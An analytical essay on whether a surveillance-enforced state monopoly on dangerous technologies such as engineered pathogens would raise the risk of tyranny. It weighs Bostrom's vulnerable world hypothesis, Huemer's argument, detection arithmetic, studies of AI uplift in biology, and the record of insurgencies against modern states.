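# Would a surveillance-based state monopoly on dangerous technology make tyranny more likely than the default?

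## What is the proposal, and what is the default it is compared with?

Under a state monopoly on a dangerous technology, only the state, or bodies it licenses and watches, may hold that technology. Nuclear weapons are the familiar example. Nine states have them, and no private group is believed ever to have had one, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Governments could maintain this monopoly without watching their whole populations because a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to make.

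The proposal is to extend the monopoly to future technologies that may have no such bottleneck, with enough surveillance to enforce the ban. Its purpose is to prevent destructive misuse, meaning the deliberate use of a technology by individuals or small groups to cause mass death or comparable damage. If destructive power becomes easy to obtain, a free society has to stop everyone willing to use it, because a single failure could kill millions of people. Catching most offenders afterwards, as societies do with ordinary crime, would not be enough. Critics answer that the proposal could itself produce tyranny.

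In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called biology "by far the area I'm most worried about", because it is potentially destructive and hard to defend against (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He feared that AI might make mass killing much easier for disturbed, unskilled people. The general argument is older and does not depend on AI.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

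Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, and he points out that we cannot un-invent a technology.

Bostrom's main illustration is a counterfactual he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Suppose he had also discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy would fail, because other physicists would discover the same thing. If governments banned nuclear physics, the students and professors left without work would speculate about the reason, and some would guess right. In Bostrom's optimistic version, after a few cities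 were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, pay informants, raid homes and execute offenders on the spot, but some people would still have the materials hidden away. In his pessimistic version, societies split into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

From this he draws the vulnerable world hypothesis. It holds that if technology goes on developing, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

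1. *Limited capacity for preventive policing.* Preventive policing means detecting and stopping a forbidden act before anyone carries it out. States today cannot watch and intercept reliably enough to make illegal acts by individuals or small groups virtually impossible, even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disfavours.
2. *Limited capacity for global governance.* No reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
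3. *Diverse motivations.* People and states act from a wide range of motives, and a few actors would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

By "devastation" Bostrom means a disaster that kills at least 15 per cent of humanity, cuts world output by more than half for over ten years, or does comparable harm. That death toll is more than double the share of humanity that died in the two world wars and the Spanish flu together, and the Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less. He deliberately sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know how bad the default condition would have to be to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it. He presumes that even people who distrust government surveillance would accept far more of it if nothing else could prevent occasional region-wide destruction.

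The hypothesis covers threats from both private attackers and governments. A "Type-1 vulnerability" exists where a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive the technology, the less easy it has to be to qualify. A bulky nuclear device that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build might not qualify, but a pathogen that takes the same team a year and can kill billions from one release would. Other vulnerabilities come from governments, for instance when a new weapon gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first. A domestic monopoly does not remove that danger, and Bostrom finds it as plausible that stronger control at home would increase it as that it would reduce it.

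The ordinary tools are inadequate against a Type-1 vulnerability. Punishment does not deter people who accept their own destruction, and restrictions on materials achieve little once the materials are everywhere. The remaining option is for states to monitor their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an attack. Bostrom sketches an extreme form of this, which he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that face in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. When the software flags something suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station reviews the feed and may question the wearer or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Citizens may take the tag off only in places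 with adequate sensors of their own. The system blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until an investigation needs them. Software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, so covering the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of its GDP. He gave the tag an Orwellian name to remind readers of the other uses a government could find for it.

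Bostrom claims that the hypothesis gives a "pro tanto" reason for stronger preventive policing, meaning one that counts in its favour but that other reasons may outweigh. He does not recommend what the vignette describes. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and the strength of the reason is roughly proportional to the probability that it is true. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, which he regards as well known, and he offers "no judgment about the overall balance". The reason supports only a capacity to suppress acts that a very large supermajority strongly condemns, and other powers only so far as they help to create that capacity, so a government could not appeal to the hypothesis to justify turning the same cameras on its critics.

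Some readers reject even this much. In the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argues that even in a world with a pathogen able to kill billions, mass surveillance would be good only if a government used it to stop the pandemic and did no greater harm with it afterwards. The participant doubts that any familiar form of government would meet either condition, and adds that very good vaccines might serve instead. The remark about vaccines fits Bostrom's scheme, in which a vulnerability closes once affordable protection exists. The doubt about governments does not refute a pro tanto reason, since such a reason can be real and still be outweighed, but it bears directly on the overall verdict, which Bostrom declined to give.

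### Huemer's argument

Michael Huemer, a libertarian philosopher at the University of Colorado, came to a similar conclusion despite his politics. His blog post *The Case for Tyranny* (2020) presents the one argument against liberty that he finds hard to answer. He admits that the title overstates his position. He defends "a pretty intrusive state" and sees no interesting case for concentration camps, a ban on criticising the government or the abolition of private property.

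He begins by estimating how many future lives are at stake. If humanity lasts another million years, with an average population of 8 billion and an average lifespan of 80 years, then 100 trillion people are still to live (8 billion × 1 million ÷ 80). A decision that carries a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected loss of 100 million lives. The rest of the argument does not depend on this estimate, because even people who care only about those now alive have enough reason to fear extinction.

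Huemer thinks that freer societies have had more crime than police states such as those of the Soviet bloc, but that freedom was worth the extra crime because a criminal could do only limited damage. The worst terrorist attack killed thousands, and to kill more than that, "you had to be a government".

He argues that technology removes this limit because advanced technologies share three features that he expects to last. They become more potent, so one user can produce larger effects, and more efficient, so those effects take less money, time and expertise. They also remain "pervertable", meaning that any technology that can do great good can also do great harm in the wrong hands. For example, a cheap genetic-engineering device that let an amateur design a cute, long-lived kitten would also let him design a virus that spreads like Covid-19 and kills like AIDS. If these trends continue far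 enough, he concludes, a single person will be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily, and because people are diverse, at least one of the world's 8 billion will think that is a good idea.

Huemer then considers three solutions. The first is tight control of the few most dangerous technologies, which he says has worked so far but may fail when there are many of them and nobody can foresee every method of attack. The second is defensive technology, but its developers can't foresee every attack either, and he thinks defence generally loses to offence. That leaves the third, which is to end privacy. Everyone, "especially" government officials, would be watched closely at all times so that others could step in when somebody started trying to destroy the world. He leaves a fourth option blank and asks for someone to fill it in.

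The weak point in the argument is the extrapolation, which has no date. One commenter on the post replied that technologies do not go from minor to world-ending threats overnight, so lesser disasters would come first and give some warning. Huemer's three trends give no reason to expect an overnight jump, but they do not rule one out.

Another commenter asked why anyone should trust the state with such things, given how many people states have killed. Huemer replied in a comment of 15 July 2020 that if every individual could destroy the species, it would almost certainly be gone within a year, whereas if only the largest governments could, its expected life would be many orders of magnitude longer. He reasoned that almost everyone wants to survive, so a large group will very rarely make the wrong decision. This is persuasive where a group really does decide, but Huemer complains in the same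 post that the US president controls 4,000 nuclear weapons and may legally order a first strike at any time, for any reason. A monopoly of that kind is an enormous gain because it cuts the number of possible destroyers from billions to a handful, but it lacks the safety of a collective decision. A good deal therefore depends on monitoring officials, and Huemer does not explain who would do it.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum made the same point. One of them, commenting on Leong's (2020) link post *Mike Huemer on The Case for Tyranny*, objected that universal monitoring creates a single point of failure and gives unaccountable rulers bad incentives. According to a later comment there, Huemer called the vulnerable world hypothesis "the strongest argument for a strong state" in a 2021 interview. He was also interested in "distributed monitoring", an idea he had come across in Neal Stephenson's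 writing, but was not ready to advocate it.

### Three degrees of monopoly

How much power the state needs depends on the technology, and a monopoly can stop well short of the High-tech Panopticon.

The mildest degree is control of materials and equipment. Bostrom's example is the DNA synthesis machine, which builds genetic sequences to order. A state could limit synthesis to a few closely monitored providers who sell it as a service, instead of letting anybody buy a machine. Biologists could still get their DNA, and the authorities would learn about their orders but nothing about the rest of their lives.

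Licensing and monitoring facilities and users goes further, because it puts people under scrutiny as well as objects. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program covers laboratories that work with agents and toxins that could severely threaten public, animal or plant health, according to *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016) from the CDC, the national public health agency. The programme's activities include registering institutions, security risk assessments and inspections, according to APHIS, the agriculture department's inspection service. The programme denied access to 18 individuals, according to its annual report for 2024 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025), and issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025. These are small numbers for a country of over 300 million people, nearly all of whom will never have any contact with the scheme. Bostrom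 sees two gaps in such rules. An attacker can look for a country with laxer ones, and the rules concentrate on samples of organisms even though information and technique increasingly matter.

Ubiquitous surveillance is continuous monitoring of the whole population, including people who aren't suspected of anything. Bostrom's example is the High-tech Panopticon. He also mentions a partial version in which only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" would have to wear the tag.

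Controls on materials and on licensed users both count as targeted control. Bostrom suggests that a practical effort might begin with these, but cautions that they cover only some scenarios and perhaps only for a time. Where an attack requires a rare substance, a special machine or training in a particular kind of laboratory, the state can guard that bottleneck and leave everyone else alone. The case for watching the whole population needs the stronger premise that some technology will arrive with no such bottleneck.

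### What the default includes

The comparison is between a future with the monopoly and a future without it. The second is the default, and it includes the growth in state power, surveillance and AI that would occur anyway. Present freedoms are therefore the wrong baseline. Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition" is also the wrong baseline, despite the similar name, because it describes a world in which states police their citizens imperfectly. The default future may no longer fit that description, even if nobody adopts a monopoly.

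In symbols, the quantity in dispute is

P(tyranny | monopoly) − P(tyranny | default).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of tyranny over the next century is 10 per cent without a monopoly and 13 per cent with one. The monopoly then adds three percentage points. A critic who blames it for all 13 is including ten that would exist without it. A monopoly could also make tyranny less likely.

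There are reasons to think the default figure is well above zero. Bostrom describes how societies could drift into near-total surveillance without any shock, through consumer applications, targeted advertising, public anger at child abuse or small-scale terrorism and, in authoritarian states, the wish to suppress opposition. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) cites Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who found that AI surveillance was spreading faster, and to more countries, than experts had commonly understood. Feldstein added that even democracies with strong legal traditions frequently fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a period of very rapid AI-driven change could let regimes entrench themselves and last an extremely long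 time, although better surveillance could also help to find bioterrorists and people plotting a coup. Both futures are therefore likely to contain a great deal of monitoring, but they differ in how much there is, who controls it and under what rules.

The default also includes what governments would do after a successful attack. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that an overreaction to misuse could lead to an entrenched totalitarian regime. A country that refuses a monopoly in calm times may build a harsher one in a panic. Bostrom's argument about timing starts from this possibility.

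The default also includes the attacks that the monopoly is meant to prevent. Amodei lists "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power" separately among the main dangers from AI, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*. A state monopoly should reduce destruction by private actors, but it may make seizing power easier. Showing that it raised the risk of tyranny would not be enough to show that it was a mistake. Bostrom thinks some increase in that risk might be worth accepting in return for the protection.

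### Two objections

Opponents of a monopoly make two complaints that are easily confused. The first, lost resistance, is that citizens who are closely watched and barred from holding the most powerful technologies could no longer use organised violence to remove or restrain a bad government. The second, abuse of power, is that officials could use the monopoly and its surveillance for purposes other than preventing mass killing.

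Bostrom mentions both dangers separately. Better tools of social control could help despotic regimes protect themselves from rebellion. Ubiquitous surveillance could also let a dominant ideology or an intolerant majority impose itself on every part of life, so that people with unpopular beliefs or unusual ways of living could no longer protect themselves by staying anonymous.

The distinction matters because either problem can occur without the other. A democracy might have a majority that likes its government and its cameras, and police who use those cameras to harass a small religious minority. Nobody would rebel, because the majority is content and the minority is too weak. The abuse would still be serious, even if every household owned a rifle. Alternatively, a scrupulous government might keep a surveillance system in reserve for decades and never misuse it, while its citizens lost any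 chance of overthrowing a worse successor who switched it on. Bostrom calls building such a system "turnkey totalitarianism".

The two complaints therefore need different evidence. Evidence about lost resistance comes from how rebels have fared against modern armies, and evidence about abuse comes from how police forces, intelligence services and regulators have behaved. The strength of each complaint also depends on the default. Lost resistance counts against the monopoly only to the extent that citizens would otherwise have kept the ability to defeat their government, and abuse counts only to the extent that officials would not have gained much the same powers anyway.

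## How much destructive misuse could such a monopoly prevent?

A monopoly prevents an attack only if somebody would otherwise have tried it and succeeded, so its value depends on how many people want to commit mass murder, how many of them are able to, and how many of those the authorities would miss. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment would deter. One in a million is 8,000 people worldwide.

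### The arithmetic of detection

Suppose that each of those 8,000 people makes one attempt a year. The expected number of successful attacks a year is

N × r × a × c × m

where N is the population, r is the share of people whom nothing deters, a is the number of attempts each of them makes in a year, c is the chance that an attempt works if nobody interferes, and m is the miss rate, meaning the share of attempts that escape detection. If the technology is so easy that every unhindered attempt works, c is 1 and the total is 8,000 × m. To keep it below 0.01 a year, the miss rate must stay below 0.01 ÷ 8,000, or 1.25 in a million. Even that target is not very safe. It allows one expected success per century, and if attacks are independent of each other, the chance of at least one in a century is about 63 per cent.

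The system would also flag innocent people. At a rate of one false alarm per million people per day, it would raise about 8,000 false alarms a day, against about 22 genuine attempts, so roughly one alarm in 366 would be real. That is a very low error rate, since the average person would be wrongly flagged once in about 2,700 years. If the software wrongly flagged each person once a decade, it would raise about 2.2 million false alarms a day. The number of false alarms depends on how many people the state watches, so it would not fall if there were fewer attackers. Operators can usually reduce misses by lowering the threshold for an alarm, but this increases false alarms.

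Bostrom notes that whether an attack can be intercepted depends on how long it takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are and whether they look different from innocent activity. Preparation time makes a large difference. If an attack takes an afternoon to prepare, the system has one chance to detect it and must catch 99.999875 per cent of attempts. If preparation takes a year and the system has an independent chance of detecting it each day, a daily chance of about 3.7 per cent achieves the same result. Assuming independence is optimistic, because an attacker who has found a blind spot can stay in it all year.

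The table below changes one assumption at a time and keeps the target of 0.01 successes a year.

| Assumption changed | Successes a year with no detection | Highest tolerable miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 1.25 in a million |
| Half as many undeterrable people | 4,000 | 2.5 in a million |
| One attempt each per decade | 800 | 12.5 in a million |
| 1 in 100 attempts would work | 80 | 125 in a million |
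| 1 in 10,000 attempts would work | 0.8 | 12,500 in a million |
| 1 in a million attempts would work | 0.008 | No detection needed |

Because the terms multiply, a tenfold change in any of them has the same effect, so the term we know least about matters most. That term is c, the chance that an attempt would work. It is close to 1 in Bostrom's "easy nukes" story and may be close to zero for an amateur who tries to build a biological weapon today. No realistic system of surveillance is good enough if c is close to 1, and none is needed if c is close to zero.

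Halving the number of attackers would halve the expected number of attacks, but Bostrom estimates that it would cut the risk of civilizational devastation by only 5 or 10 per cent. This is because nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker or many thousands. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between the halved number and the original. If the number needed could span four powers of ten, each equally likely, the chance of that is about 7.5 per cent (log₁₀ 2 ÷ 4).

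### How many attackers, and how capable?

One objection is that almost nobody wants to commit the misuse such a monopoly would prevent. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says there is so little terrorism because most people do not want to commit any, since "they're busy". The article adds that the few who do want to seldom have the expertise and resources that a lethal biological weapon requires.

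The reply is that even if attackers are rare, one success could be catastrophic. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, which the same article quotes, Amodei fears that many malicious but otherwise average people exist and that, given an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". Bostrom similarly argues that, for some technologies, trying to change people's motives would achieve nothing unless it left nobody willing to attack. He also expects imitation, since one spectacular attack would give many other people the idea.

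Manheim and Amodei disagree less than they seem to. Amodei's warning applies only if there is an easy method, and Manheim describes a world without one. People have rarely had both the motive and the ability when the task was hard, but we can't infer from this what would happen if it became easy.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement whose leader prophesied an imminent apocalypse, is the best test of what motive and money can do on their own. It had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and outsiders estimated its wealth at hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Bostrom, it sought both nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. It never obtained a nuclear weapon, and its repeated biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. It did make the nerve agent sarin, which its members released on the Tokyo underground in March 1995, killing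 13 people and injuring thousands. The attack fell many orders of magnitude short of the group's aims.

Surveillance had little to do with the group's failure. The group had land, buildings and companies, and the police were already preparing to raid it when it attacked the subway. Closer monitoring of its purchases and premises would probably have stopped it sooner, without surveillance of everyone else in Japan.

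One reason for such failures is that a biological weapon takes many steps and all of them have to work. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that seven steps with a 50 per cent chance each give less than a 1 per cent chance overall. She concludes that help with some of the steps leaves an unskilled attacker's odds extremely low. That is correct, but a technology that helps a little with every step is far more dangerous than one that solves a single step completely. Making one of the seven steps certain only doubles the overall chance, from 0.8 to 1.6 per cent, while raising every step from 50 to 90 per cent increases it sixtyfold, to 48 per cent.

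### Who belongs to the residual

The figure of one in a million implies that the residual is a fixed share of humanity. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that people enter and leave it, and that policymakers should ask what experiences lead people into it. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of those who enter. Some of its subjects adopt the regime's contempt for life, while others become so disillusioned that they hate humanity in general.

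Ćirković names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. As a young astrophysicist, she sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. Years later, she receives a message from an alien civilization and invites it to invade the Earth. Ćirković derives a vicious circle from this. Governments that strengthen surveillance and policing to contain the residual could slide towards totalitarianism, which would radicalise more people and enlarge the residual. He proposes resisting totalitarian movements, deradicalising the people they have damaged and mapping future technologies in advance so that researchers can avoid the worst.

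If Ćirković is right, r in the formula depends on the policy. A monopoly that doubled the number of attackers would have to halve its miss rate to keep the number it misses from rising. But the evidence for this effect is thin, because he argues from a novel and a general literature on totalitarian ideology, without data on actual attackers. The novel only partly supports him, since Ye's chief collaborator is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism. And if Bostrom is right that halving the residual would barely reduce the risk of devastation, doubling it would barely raise that risk either.

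### What present AI changes

AI mainly affects c, the chance that an attempt would work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence. In that study, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked without instruction on five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

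The models made no significant difference to the main outcome, completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The group with AI showed signs of a smaller benefit, doing better on four of the five tasks and generally getting further through the procedures. Using a statistical model fitted afterwards, the researchers estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

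This null result is weak evidence of no effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but so few people finished in either group that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The success rates also cannot be used as estimates of c, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to carry out the whole process.

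METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reports that one of OpenAI's models had already outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Yet both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Poor advice also contributed to the participants' failures. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* reports that the research groups SecureBio and RAND examined the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. A lack of manual skill may persist for years, but newer models tend to give fewer wrong answers.

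AI already helps novices a great deal with tasks that need only a computer. The most striking result in the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) is that, on eight sets of such tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The review concludes that AI helps mainly with digital work and that physical execution remains a substantial barrier. It also cites an analysis arguing that researchers overstate this barrier, and automated laboratories are starting to take over some of the manual work. No published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen that researchers then built and tested.

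The trial used models from mid-2025, and developers are less confident about their successors. In September 2026 Anthropic stated that its 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, which was used in the trial, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. For current models, the company said, "we cannot make that same assurance", as quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic*. This statement concerns trained users, who already have lab skills and can judge a model's answers, so it does not show that novices can now match them. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, still considers the net effect of models such as Claude on biosecurity risk relatively limited, according to Enikos.gr's *New York Times*, a summary of that newspaper's analysis. He expects that models built specifically for biology could change this.

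Computer attacks don't require laboratory work that would slow an amateur down. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*, reports Anthropic's claims that elaborate attacks no longer require sophisticated skills and that lone individuals can now create threats that were impossible a year earlier. But killing large numbers of people is much harder with software than with a pathogen, so easier hacking alone does not amount to misuse destructive enough to justify a monopoly.

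Anthropic's report also describes five actual attempts at misuse that could have supported biological weapons, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*. In one, a user wanted help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The application described civilian researchers, but Anthropic connected the work to a military research institute. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu experiments. Anthropic judged that Claude had given only limited help, partly because the company's filters had kept the researcher from using stronger versions of Claude. A third involved a state-associated laboratory that worked with live viruses.

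These are a company's own accounts of the most notable cases it found, and in each the research could have had a legitimate purpose. We can't tell from them how many attackers there are. But the cases with a known setting involve professional researchers and institutions, and none resembles the disturbed amateur Amodei warns about.

### What the monopoly leaves untouched

A state monopoly would restrain private actors, but military institutes and state laboratories would keep their access. Governments have done most of the work on biological weapons, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme after signing the 1972 treaty that prohibits them.

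Insiders are a separate problem because they already have access. Chan and colleagues note that insiders can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring. The standard example is the anthrax letters sent to American news organisations and two senators in autumn 2001, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had acted alone in sending them. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

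In 2011, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the scientific part of the FBI's investigation. It found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters had come from, and that the link to a flask in Ivins's keeping was weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. It did not assess the other evidence or judge whether he was guilty. If Ivins was the attacker, as the FBI concluded, he was the sort of person a state monopoly would license. Otherwise, someone able to prepare and send anthrax escaped one of the largest investigations in the bureau's history.

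When a technology is difficult, insiders can pose more risk than everyone else combined. In the last row of the table, one attempt in a million works, so 8,000 outsiders produce 0.008 expected successes a year. If the same one-in-a-million share of 100,000 licensed specialists is undeterrable, they include 0.1 attackers on average. If a specialist's attempt has a one-in-ten chance of working, specialists add 0.01 expected successes a year, more than all the outsiders. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds wherever expertise and access are scarce. Surveillance of the general public would then target the smaller part of the risk.

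Theft also weakens a monopoly by creating new holders of the technology. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch contractor, took home designs for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The designs helped Pakistan build its bomb, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Digital technologies are even easier to steal, because the owner still has the original after a file is copied and may not notice the theft. According to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?*, Anthropic reported what it called an industrial-scale covert campaign to copy one model's abilities into another. Anyone can get a model without stealing it if its developers publish it for download.

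### Why nuclear controls have worked

Nuclear non-proliferation is the strongest precedent for a monopoly. Every bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes reactors or enrichment plants that are large, expensive and hard to hide. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The inspectors count the material and check their figures against the operators' records to see whether any is missing. Someone who can design a bomb but has no fissile material is not much of a threat, so the authorities can leave most physicists alone.

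If such a bottleneck lets the state watch 100,000 people instead of 8 billion, the same false-alarm rate produces one false alarm every ten days instead of 8,000 a day, and officers can investigate each one properly. An attacker also has to pass through a place the authorities are already watching, which makes a low miss rate much easier to achieve.

Nuclear controls have an excellent record against private groups, even though both Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda wanted a bomb. Their record against governments is mixed, since India, Pakistan and North Korea all acquired bombs after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. The controls also depend on enrichment staying difficult. Bostrom would therefore discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make the process cheaper and easier to conceal. He doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would be worth that risk.

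Biology lacks an equally good bottleneck. A pathogen reproduces, so a thief needs only a trace of it, and an inventory may show no loss. The nearest equivalent is DNA synthesis, which Chan and colleagues call a critical control point, though they describe two ways it is weakening. Screening has relied largely on similarity to known dangerous sequences, and AI can produce different sequences that do the same thing. Synthesis is also moving from specialised facilities to benchtop machines, whose owners can make DNA without ordering it from anyone.

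## Can armed citizens defeat a modern state today?

The complaint about lost resistance has force only if citizens could otherwise defeat their government, and writers disagree about whether they still could.

*The Concealment of the State* (Lindsey, 2013) calls violent resistance to a developed state a "delusion". Lindsey is a political theorist who draws on the anarchist tradition, so he is not arguing out of sympathy for governments. He compares citizens today to medieval peasants facing mounted knights, and he considers the weapons and surveillance of rich states practically invincible. He also thinks that rebels in such states have nobody to target, because power is spread among politicians who come and go and many anonymous officials. His examples of futile violence are the letter bombs of 2011, one sent to the chief executive of Deutsche Bank and another that wounded an employee of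 Italy's tax collection service.

We can infer little about a mass uprising from a few people sending bombs by post. Lindsey accepts that organised violence can topple an authoritarian state with a visible strongman, such as Muammar Gaddafi's Libya. A democracy that turned into a tyranny might well acquire a strongman too. Lindsey could then no longer argue that there is no target, though his point about the state's superior force would still apply.

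Bentham (2014) takes the opposite view in *RE*, a reply to Franco Cortese's claim that technology has made the American right to bear arms redundant. Bentham lists Yugoslavia, Somalia, Lebanon, Libya, Syria and Mali as modern states that fell into civil war because determined groups took up light weapons. He argues that a government fighting at home can't use its heaviest weapons, because that would destroy its own cities and drive bystanders to the rebels. Soldiers would also desert, saboteurs would damage the economy and foreign governments might help the rebels. He concludes that lightly armed militias could remove any sufficiently unpopular regime.

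But a country can fall into civil war without the rebels winning, and most of the states on that list were poor or already divided. Libya's rebels also had NATO air support. The novelist David Brin, commenting below Bentham's essay, added that an American uprising would probably face as many armed loyalists as it had rebels, along with heavily armed local police. He thought everything would depend on the troops' morale.

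Welsh (2013), in *Modern Violence, Resistance, and the Calculus of Revolution*, takes a position between the two, arguing that insurgents with modern weapons are very good at making territory ungovernable but cannot protect anything they build there, because the state will find and bomb it. On this view, armed citizens could deny their government control of large areas for years without ever replacing it.

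### The record since 1800

*Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) provides the most useful evidence on this question. It covers 286 insurgencies that ended between 1800 and 2005. Each had at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 casualties on each side, and rebels who relied mainly on guerrilla warfare. The state "wins" if it destroys the insurgent organisation or the war ends without political concessions. It "loses" if it concedes all or nearly all of the rebels' demands, such as independence or the removal of the country's leaders. Anything in between is a draw, such as when rebels disarm in return for cabinet seats.

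Great powers won nearly 81 per cent of these wars before the First World War and 40 per cent afterwards. Other states' win rate fell from 80 to 33 per cent. These percentages do not separate draws from defeats, but the coefficients of the paper's simplest statistical model imply roughly the following split.

| Outcome for the state | 1800–1917 | 1918–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 80% | 38% |
| Draw | 11% | 24% |
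| Loss | 9% | 38% |

Rebels who managed to fight a guerrilla war after 1918 got most of what they wanted more than a third of the time, so modern states don't seem to be invincible in general.

Lyall and Wilson attribute the change to mechanisation. Nineteenth-century armies took their food and fodder from the local population, usually by force, and through this constant contact they came to know the people there. A mechanised army brings its supplies from home, lives on large bases and needs many of its soldiers to run and repair vehicles, so it struggles to tell insurgents from bystanders. When it punishes both, people who would have stayed neutral have a reason to join the rebels, who at least offer some protection. In Vietnam, American officials judged hamlets guarded by marines on foot more reliable than similar hamlets guarded by mechanised army units.

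To test this, they counted soldiers per armoured vehicle in each state's army the year before the war. The least mechanised quarter of armies had more than 834 soldiers per vehicle, and the most mechanised quarter had between 11 and 108. Moving from the least to the most mechanised quarter cut a state's chance of winning by about half in the wars after 1918. States that deployed more than 25 helicopters also did worse.

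The explanation is plausible, but many other things changed after 1918, including the spread of nationalism and the retreat of the European empires. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval that runs from a fall of 7 per cent to a fall of 89 per cent. If the explanation is right, past rebel victories give little reason to expect success against a state that watches everyone, because the armies lost for lack of information and such a state would have plenty.

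### What helps rebels win

Lyall and Wilson also tested several rival explanations. The table gives their results for the wars of 1918 to 2005, with other factors held constant.

| Condition | Change in the state's chance of winning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rebels have both foreign aid and a refuge in a neighbouring country | −87% | −119% to −52% |
| The state is a foreign occupier | −59% | −86% to −27% |
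| The state has a highly mechanised army | −50% | −89% to −7% |
| The fighting takes place at high altitude | No significant effect | – |
| The state has a large share of world military and economic power | No significant effect | – |

The first interval includes falls in probability of more than 100 per cent, which are impossible, and this shows how rough these estimates are. The ranking is still informative. Foreign help matters most, and citizens cannot supply it themselves. A revolt in a country with friendly neighbours and no hostile great power nearby would probably not receive it.

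The result for terrain contradicts a common belief that mountains favour guerrillas. It may differ from earlier results because this study measured the altitude of the area where the fighting took place, while earlier studies measured the terrain of whole countries. More surprisingly, national power helped states before 1918 but made no clear difference afterwards, so a rich country cannot count on its wealth alone.

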